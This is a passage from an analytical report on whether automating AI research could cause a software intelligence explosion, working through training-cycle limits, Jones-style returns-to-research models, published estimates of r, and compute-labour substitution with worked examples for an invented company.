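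How much each kind of cycle contributes to the total gain has to be measured, and outsiders have little data. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable answers. Those figures would help forecasters more than another estimate of the doubling time.

### Can better algorithms shorten the training run?

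In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson respond to the training problem by arguing that better algorithms also make training more efficient. A company can use part of that gain to shorten its training runs. If a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the company could cut the run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

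If each training run takes a fixed fraction *k* of the previous run's time, the formula for shrinking doublings also gives the total training time. With a first run of two months, all the runs together take 20 months if *k* is 0.9 and 8 months if *k* is 0.75. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They also argue that the length of a run is partly a business decision. When progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is finished, so companies would have good reason to prefer shorter runs.

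The argument works if *k* stays fixed. The condition given in the main text, that each run is somewhat shorter than the last, is not enough. For example, runs of 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 months and so on keep getting shorter but never drop below one month, so an infinite series of them would take infinite time.

Shortening training runs also uses up software progress that could have improved capability. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much this slows the acceleration. His central guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, so it uses a sixth doubling for speed instead of capability. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration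 takes about 20% longer.

The duration ratio *s* rises from about 0.87 to 0.89. Davidson's adjustment slows the halving forecast much more, because that forecast assumes the pace doubles after every doubling. With one doubling added for training, the pace doubles only after every two, which raises *s* from 0.5 to about 0.71. The invented company then needs about 40 months for its ten doublings instead of 24.

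That calculation assumes that companies have been gradually shortening their runs all along. Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives while runs still take 100 days. In that model, software capability takes about three times as long to reach infinity, for instance 16 months instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. He concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless runs are already much shorter when it begins, or companies find large gains that need no retraining, such as more efficient ways of running a finished model.

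All these spreadsheet runs still end in a singularity, and Ord's theorem explains why they can. The model treats training as continuous, so each day's better algorithms immediately add to the AI's ability. Because the model has no minimum cycle time, it can show how much training slows an explosion but not whether a minimum cycle time would stop it.

There are good reasons to expect a minimum cycle length. The first is that training runs get shorter only if companies choose to shorten them. Forethought notes that companies normally use efficiency gains to train more capable models, and a company that puts the whole 30-fold gain into capability still has a two-month run. The halving forecast would require companies to change this practice drastically. To get from a three-month cycle to one of 17 hours, a company has to halve its training time seven times. If training efficiency improves in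 step with the software level, the company has gained nine doublings of efficiency by the start of the tenth, and it has to use seven of them for speed, which leaves two for better models.

Shortening the cycle also depends on being able to finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips. Davidson assumes this is possible, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if it isn't. Some steps in training and testing have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are available. After training, staff or AI systems still have to check the new model before they rely on it, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists rising validation costs among the things that could limit long-term growth. These constraints make a minimum cycle length of zero very unlikely, but they don't establish whether the minimum is a month, a week or a day.

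### The example with a minimum cycle

Suppose the invented company can never complete a cycle in less than three months, and that no cycle yields more than one doubling. Its first doubling takes 12 months and its second takes 6, as in the halving forecast. The third takes 3 months, and so does every doubling after that:

12 + 6 + (8 × 3) = 42 months.

The company reaches its thousandfold gain in month 42 instead of month 24. From month 18 onwards, its software level grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

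The effect depends on how long the minimum is and how fast the doublings would shrink without it. The table gives the months needed for ten doublings.

| Shortest possible doubling | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 24 | 39 | 78 |
| One week | 25 | 39 | 78 |
| One month | 29 | 40 | 78 |
| Three months | 42 | 48 | 78 |
| Six months | 66 | 68 | 81 |

A minimum of three months adds a year and a half to the halving forecast. It doesn't change the forecast with *s* at 0.9, because even the tenth doubling there takes more than four months. A minimum of a week removes the singularity from every column but barely changes the dates. For forecasting the thousandfold gain, whether the shortest cycle is one month or six therefore matters much more than whether it could ever reach zero.

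Forethought gives roughly three months as the training time for a new top model, so the 42-month figure assumes that nobody shortens it. That is probably too pessimistic, because the company could cut the time to one month by giving up fewer than two doublings of efficiency. However, the three months cover only the training run, and a full cycle also includes the experiments before it and the checks after it.

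The assumption of one doubling per cycle matters just as much. If every three-month cycle from month 18 on produced a fourfold gain, the last eight doublings would take one year instead of two, and the company would reach its target in month 30.

### Four phases of an explosion

A minimum cycle time changes the shape of the whole curve. Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
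2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycle gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine speed.
4. Improvements run out and the curve levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear. For the invented company, month 0 falls in the second phase and the third phase begins in month 18.

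The second phase is the most likely to mislead a forecaster. The growth rate in her data keeps rising, and a curve with a singularity may fit the data very well. But Ord points out in a footnote that the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of this phase, so any neat accelerating curve fits only the earlier part. If she extrapolates such a curve, her forecast will keep accelerating past the point where the actual acceleration fades.

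The length of the third phase depends on how much room there is for improvement. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient, or about 40 doublings, before it reaches physical limits. Under the halving forecast, these doublings would take 24 months, while the company with a three-month minimum would need 11 years. Forethought also finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow down much earlier, after about a thousandfold gain, which is the company's target.

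Ord warns that even a one-time tenfold speed-up, with no singularity, would bring many of the same dangers. Safety research, decisions inside the company and society's response may not speed up nearly as much. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. A rival three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

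## Estimating how quickly improvements get harder to find

Even a company with very short research cycles will slow down if each improvement takes far more work to find than the last. The halving forecast leaves out this effect. In it, the tenth doubling of the software level takes no more research than the first. Economists have studied the same problem in older industries, often with a model that Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The model has two exponents, and the gap between them determines the duration ratio.

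### Jones's model with AI researchers

Jones wrote about whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI. If A is the software level and L is research labour, then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β),

where *c* is a constant that depends on the units. If the growth rate doubles, the doubling time halves.

The parallel exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress becomes when more research is done in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

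The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software level, A, rises. At β = 0, a team of fixed size can double A at the same pace forever. At β = 1, each doubling takes the same team twice as long as the one before. AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once.

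With human researchers and a positive β, a company has to keep hiring just to keep its growth rate steady. At full automation, better software enlarges the workforce without any hiring, and with a fixed stock of chips L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Each time A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes

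s = 2^(β−λ)

times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long, and below 1 each takes longer than the last.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines r more intuitively, as the number of times the software level doubles when researchers double the total work they have ever done on software. The study illustrates an r below 1 with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. If the first doubling of the software level takes two papers, the second six and the third 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

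For *s* to be one half, λ has to exceed β by exactly 1. If adding researchers never speeds up research more than proportionally, and ideas never get easier to find, the halving forecast holds only in the extreme case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

Suppose instead that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 at the invented company, so that r is 1.2. After ten doublings, it has 1,024 times as much research labour, which by itself would make research 64 times as fast. But improvements have become 32 times as hard to find, so the company progresses only twice as fast as it did in month 0. Each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, all ten take about 90 months.

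Setting λ to 0.5 and β to 0.6 roughly swaps the difficulty and the labour effect. Then r is 0.83, the company ends up progressing half as fast as it began, and the ten doublings take about 167 months, compared with 120 under constant growth.

A forecaster needs to know the starting pace of progress as well as r. The company with r at 1.2 has mathematically explosive growth, since its curve reaches infinity after about 15 years, but its thousandfold gain still takes seven and a half years, only two and a half fewer than with constant growth. Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

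Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that automating research may speed up economy-wide growth if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, but may not cause runaway growth by itself.

### Evidence from older technologies

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, so the industry kept up that pace only by putting in far more labour and capital.

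In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites this result along with figures from studies of medicine and farming. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first.

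He uses the Moore's law result against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models an AI system's rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement takes. He supposes that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and software advances. If so, recalcitrance must have been inversely proportional to capacity. Once the system supplies the design effort itself, its growth rate rises in proportion to its intelligence, which reaches infinity after 18 months. In Jones's terms, Bostrom has set β to 0 and λ to 1, which gives the halving forecast.

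Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He is right, so the history doesn't support setting β to 0. But his correction changes the forecast less than it seems to. From 1971 to 2014, chips doubled about 21 times while research effort grew about 18-fold, or roughly four doublings, so r for chips is about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think these may be too high. If software had an r of 5 and λ were 1, the invented company would need about 28 months for its ten doublings instead of 24.

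An 18-fold fall in productivity is therefore compatible with a very fast explosion, because the speed depends on how much progress each doubling of effort produces. However, the comparison overstates the returns to software research, because the chip industry increased its labour and capital together, while the invented company can increase only its labour. As Chan and colleagues point out, returns to labour alone must be lower than returns to all inputs combined.

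Thorstad's stronger objection is to what Bostrom measures. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. That result depends on how performance is measured, since chess's Elo scale is already logarithmic. Even so, a forecaster can't apply an r estimated for chips to intelligence.

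AI researchers might still face diminishing returns. Thorstad grants that they would find it easier than people do to keep up with a growing body of knowledge. But he argues that fishing-out "is a feature of problems, not agents", so changing the researchers doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. Jones's model is consistent with this, since β stays the same whoever does the research.

The better reply is that the AI workforce also grows. Cunningham and colleagues separate two ways in which better software affects the next improvement. It changes how hard that improvement is to find, which contributes 1 − β, and it supplies more AI labour, which contributes λ at full automation. Progress accelerates if the two add up to more than 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first contribution alone is well below 1, and the same seems to be true of software. Thorstad's evidence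 is about that first contribution. He warns that even mildly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of improvement, but the workforce compounds over the same rounds. Whether it compounds fast enough depends on r, which cannot be determined from general evidence that ideas get harder to find.

For much of human history, the workforce did grow with its own output. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, argues that more people produced more ideas, and better technology could then feed more people, so population growth sped up as the population rose. Thorstad recounts that a 1960 model extrapolated this acceleration to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites have the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

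Kremer's case shows that the kind of loop in the AI forecasts can accelerate for a very long time. That loop ended when richer families chose to have fewer children, which slowed population growth, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people. An AI company could weaken its own loop in a similar way, for instance by moving chips from research to paying customers. L would then rise more slowly than A, even if ideas were no harder to find.

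### Estimates for software

Nobody can observe β directly, but a period of steady growth reveals r. If software improves at a constant rate while the research workforce grows, the extra labour must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. In Jones's model this means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L.

If the software level doubles every year and the workforce every two years, r is 2.

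Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied Jones's model to computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and got a central estimate below 1. Most estimates for other kinds of software are above 1. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals for chess and 90% intervals for the other fields.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tadepalli |
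| Linear programming | 1.1 | none given | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition, older estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | none given | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | none given | Eth and Davidson |

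The row for language models is the most relevant, and the only one whose range is entirely above 1. That estimate and the newer one for image recognition come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize.

Counting researchers is one of the weak points in estimating r. Chan and colleagues note that Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted, the estimate of r is wrong.

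The choice of research inputs can move r across the threshold. In Tadepalli's central estimate, AI efficiency doubles about every 9 months and the number of staff at the leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months, so r is 1.07. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure instead would put r above 4. Counting experiment compute as well as labour would put r at about 0.8.

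The growth of AI labour causes a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because they estimate that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have been tripling each year. But they also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If these agents added much research effort, total effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, and the same progress would imply an r below 1.

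Measures of progress vary even more. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient at a fixed level of performance. In three of them, efficiency doubles every 7 to 9 months. The fourth comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only a factor of 2.6 that was independent of scale. Counting only the scale-independent gain would put r at about 0.1.

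This last figure is probably far too pessimistic for a company that already has many chips, since it can use innovations that work only at large scale. But it also raises a doubt about every estimate in the table. Researchers made their past discoveries while computing power was growing fast, and each new scale may have given them new easy ideas to find. That would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

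Eth and Davidson account for this in their overall estimate. They first raise the figures for training efficiency, because those figures leave out later refinements to a model and new capabilities, and get an r of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for a company whose hardware stays fixed. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, and the final range includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

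For the invented company, the range is too wide to give a useful date. The table shows how long the company needs for ten doublings if the first takes 12 months.

| r | With λ = 0.6 | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 180 months | 242 months |
| 1 | 120 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 90 months | 75 months |
| 2 | 56 months | 40 months |
| 4 | 43 months | 29 months |

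The top row shows how much the time taken depends on r when nothing else grows. It isn't a forecast, since a real company would buy more chips long before a century had passed. Even at r = 4, the company takes longer than the 24 months of the halving forecast.

The two columns differ because the duration ratio depends on the gap between the exponents, and r gives only their ratio. A forecaster can estimate r from a period of steady growth, but to find the gap she also needs to estimate λ from other data, for example by comparing companies that expanded their research staff at different speeds.

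Chan and colleagues use separate values for the two exponents, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which they get by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about 17 months.

However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's version of the model rules out any λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At the invented company, Chan and colleagues' values give ten doublings in 47 months. With r unchanged, the doublings take 58 months if λ is 1 and 75 months if λ is 0.6. Chan and colleagues' own figure is only 17 months, mainly because they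 start from a much shorter first doubling.

They also point out that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year. An explosion would involve growth many times faster, with a workforce far larger than any in the data. r also has to fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits.

All these calculations start from full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do part of the work. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r at 1, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if those 4.5 points doubled total research effort, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. They put the gain since coding agents arrived at about 9% per point, so doubling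 efficiency currently raises research effort by only about 50%. They call the 9% figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate because it relies on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they think it has been rising.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The calculation so far assumes that better software only adds AI researchers of the same ability. To account for more capable models, Chan and colleagues assume that gains in training efficiency raise the effective number of researchers in the same proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, the calculation underestimates how much better models add to research, and its estimate of r is too low. Eth and Davidson similarly suggest that counting capability gains might double r.

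Tadepalli starts from the same problem and reaches a less optimistic conclusion about the loop. He writes that in Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and tracks AI's capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. In his model, extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

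If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their work eventually limits the pace of research. If only capability improves, the limit is the amount of AI labour. Suppose a company has enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. When the AI learns new kinds of task, those 10,000 are spread across more work, so the company's research output can never exceed what they and its human staff could do together, and a fixed workforce eventually makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

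Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. On this view, adding capability gains to r, as Eth and Davidson do, can be misleading, because extra capability doesn't make up for slow efficiency gains.

Tadepalli's central estimate of r is 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, because efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations.

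The capability estimate is indirect because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, with data on how long tasks take people. If long tasks become rarer in a regular way, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over a fixed share of the work that only people could do before. He estimates that share at about 60%, but he fits it to only 15 tasks, all of which took people longer than four hours. When he includes every task above one hour, the share drops to about 30%. The r for capability is then about 1.4, still higher than the r for efficiency.

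If an AI system becomes better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, Tadepalli's model counts this as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already do the task. But he prefers to measure efficiency by the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of science questions. That measure would miss most of the value of better research judgement, so the true r for efficiency could be well above 1.07. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

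The hypothetical company is already fully automated, so it meets the capability condition and only the efficiency condition remains. Tadepalli didn't design his model for that situation, but his efficiency estimate is the same kind of ratio as the r in Jones's model. With an r of 1.07, ten doublings take 99 months if λ is 1 and about 107 months if λ is 0.6. Both figures are much closer to the 120 months they would take at a constant growth rate than to the halving forecast.

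Better measurements of efficiency progress could make these dates much earlier or later. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24%. AI companies are best placed to measure this rate, for example by recording how much computing power each new model needs to complete the same set of research tasks.

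## Testing whether computing power or labour sets the pace

Jones's model has labour as its only input, so it leaves out the chips researchers use for experiments. When the invented company reaches its target, it has about a thousand times as many AI researchers as in month 0 but the same chips. If it reserves a fixed share of the chips for experiments, each researcher has about a thousandth as much experiment compute (C) as in month 0. The extra researchers can plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and test ideas on smaller models. How much this speeds up progress depends on how far labour can substitute for experiment compute.

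### How easily one input replaces the other

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. Most of this debate uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is research effort. If ideas get no harder to find and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the pace of software progress is proportional to F. Labour (L) and compute (C) both equal 1 in month 0, so F also starts at 1. The weight *a* is compute's share of the influence on research in month 0. If *a* is ½, 1% more compute helps as much as 1% more labour.

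The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily a company swaps between compute and labour. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants the most research for its money raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Many papers report ρ (rho) instead, which is negative when σ is below 1.

At σ = 0, F equals the smaller of L and C, so a surplus of either input adds nothing. If σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and F is a weighted average of the two, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Between these extremes, at σ = 1, F is the Cobb-Douglas function, C^a · L^(1−a).

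When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on the pace of research. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains, so

highest pace = a^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the ceiling on the speed-up is 2. An example is a project that needs six months of thinking and six months of experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take six months, so the pace could at most double.

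The table shows the formula's results for the invented company, assuming equal weights, a fixed number of chips and ideas that get no harder to find. The first doubling takes 12 months, as before.

| σ | ρ | Highest possible pace | Pace during the tenth doubling | Time to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 1× | 1× | 120 months |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 2× | 72 months |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7× | 4.6× | 52 months |
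| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 9× | 45 months |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 23× | 40 months |
| Infinite | 1 | no limit | 257× | 30 months |

Even the time in the last row is longer than the 24 months of the halving forecast. Compute supplies half of the research effort in month 0, so the first doubling of labour raises the pace by only 50%.

A ceiling can greatly slow the eventual pace of research while barely delaying the target date. At σ = 0.83, research in the tenth doubling is less than half as fast as at σ = 1, but the company reaches its target only five months later, because it spends most of the time on the first few doublings, before labour becomes plentiful.

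### A discount without a ceiling

At σ = 1, the chips never stop extra labour from helping, but they reduce what each gain is worth. The formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, with its exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, is a Cobb-Douglas function. As Kwa works out, doubling the pace of software progress then takes a 3.5-fold researcher speed-up. (His figure of 5.3 was for AI progress as a whole.)

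At the invented company, each doubling of labour makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The duration ratio *s* is therefore 0.68, and ten doublings take about 37 months. They take 31 months with a labour exponent of 0.7 and 56 months with an exponent of 0.3, the two ends of Greenblatt's plausible range.

He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, while the company's labour grows 1,024-fold. This matters less for the date, because the first five doublings stay roughly within his range and take 32 of the 37 months. A more serious problem is that his exponent applies to researchers who work faster, and he thinks adding researchers helps much less. If better software only gives the company more copies of the same AI researcher, 37 months is too optimistic.

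Ho and Whitfill give compute a larger weight. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its influence on output, and they guess that 59% to 75% of research money goes on compute. They settle on about two-thirds, which leaves a labour exponent of one-third. Doubling the pace then takes eight times the labour, and the company needs 52 months. Equal weights with σ at 0.71 give the same date, although only that case has a ceiling. Forecasters who argue only about σ can miss an equally large disagreement about the weights.

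The labour exponent also changes the condition for an explosion. In a Cobb-Douglas model, doubling the software level less than doubles research effort, so an explosion requires the returns to research (r) multiplied by this exponent to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply their estimates of r by a third. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimates for the other fields also come out below 1. With Greenblatt's exponent, the language-model estimate would be 1.04, just above the threshold.

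All these figures assume the company gets no more chips. Kwa writes that compute is currently tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the researcher speed-up reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast. So even if a shortage of compute would stop a software intelligence explosion, a company that keeps buying chips could still make very rapid progress.

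### What company budgets reveal about substitution

AI companies have had to choose between hiring researchers and buying compute while the prices of both changed, and their choices contain information about σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company did its research as cheaply as it could, which gives

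ln(C/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 1 buys ten times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of its budget stays the same. At σ = 2 it buys 100 times as much, and compute's share rises. At σ = 0.5 it buys only about three times as much, because extra compute is of little use without more people, and compute's share falls. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line relating the price ratio to the compute ratio on log scales.

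In Whitfill and Wu's main version, that slope is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for their uncertainty about the data. With a slope of 2.58, the invented company would need about 32 months for its ten doublings.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of the largest models. This is its research compute divided by the compute in its main training run, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the experiments and the main run more efficient in the same proportion. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertain data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable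 from zero. At σ = 0, ten times as many researchers would not speed up progress without more large experiments, and the company would need the full 120 months.

The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to them. As compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, which is how companies behave when compute can replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment still rose relative to wages. Companies paid the higher price instead of replacing the experiments with more people, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

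Whitfill and Wu found similar results when they left out 2024, used only DeepMind's data, or replaced each company's wages with local wages for skilled labour. The main version is less stable than the second, though. Its estimate falls to 1.49 when the data are restricted to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. They call this last result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting pace, so it would barely affect the invented company's first ten doublings.

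The data consist of only 27 observations from four companies. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Its near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

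They don't say which version is right. The main version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. They also acknowledge that companies' steady growth explains much of the pattern, that prices and purchases may each affect the other, and that they treat all labour as equally skilled. The study is better evidence that the estimate depends on how compute is defined than it is for any particular value of σ.

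The value of σ determines how fast ideas can get harder to find before an explosion becomes impossible. In Whitfill and Wu's model with a fixed stock of chips, explosive growth when σ is above 1 requires the usual condition that the parallel exponent λ exceeds the difficulty exponent β. At σ = 1, λ times labour's weight has to exceed β. Below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

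### What manufacturing can and cannot show

Before estimates existed for AI companies, the main evidence came from factories. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a study by Oberfield and Raval that estimates σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

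Under the CES formula, software progress accelerates only while labour's current share of influence, multiplied by r, is above 1. With equal weights and σ at 0.71, labour's share starts at one half and falls as labour becomes more plentiful. If r is 2 or less, progress never accelerates. If r is 3, acceleration ends after about a sixfold gain, and if r is 3.5, after about a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore follows for most published estimates of r, if the manufacturing figure applies to AI research.

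Epoch AI also notes that, of the software fields it compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. Its earlier article *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes a similar pattern in computing generally, where hardware and software have improved at similar rates. Faster hardware may speed up software progress by letting researchers explore more complex ideas. But both could also grow quickly because investors fund both, so their similar growth rates are weak evidence of what would happen if only labour grew. Epoch AI considers a software explosion unlikely by default, but says the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more.

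Tom Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which, with equal weights, would cap the pace of research at about 2 to 100 times its starting level. He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. A software explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

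He also argues that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises production, which may take years. Over the long run, the Cobb-Douglas function fits economies fairly well, perhaps because businesses find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. This would help only if better methods exist, and we can't tell from the manufacturing evidence whether they do.

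Another difference is that the factory estimates count workers but don't measure how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold gain from better researchers, with no extra chips, would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 at σ = 0.71.

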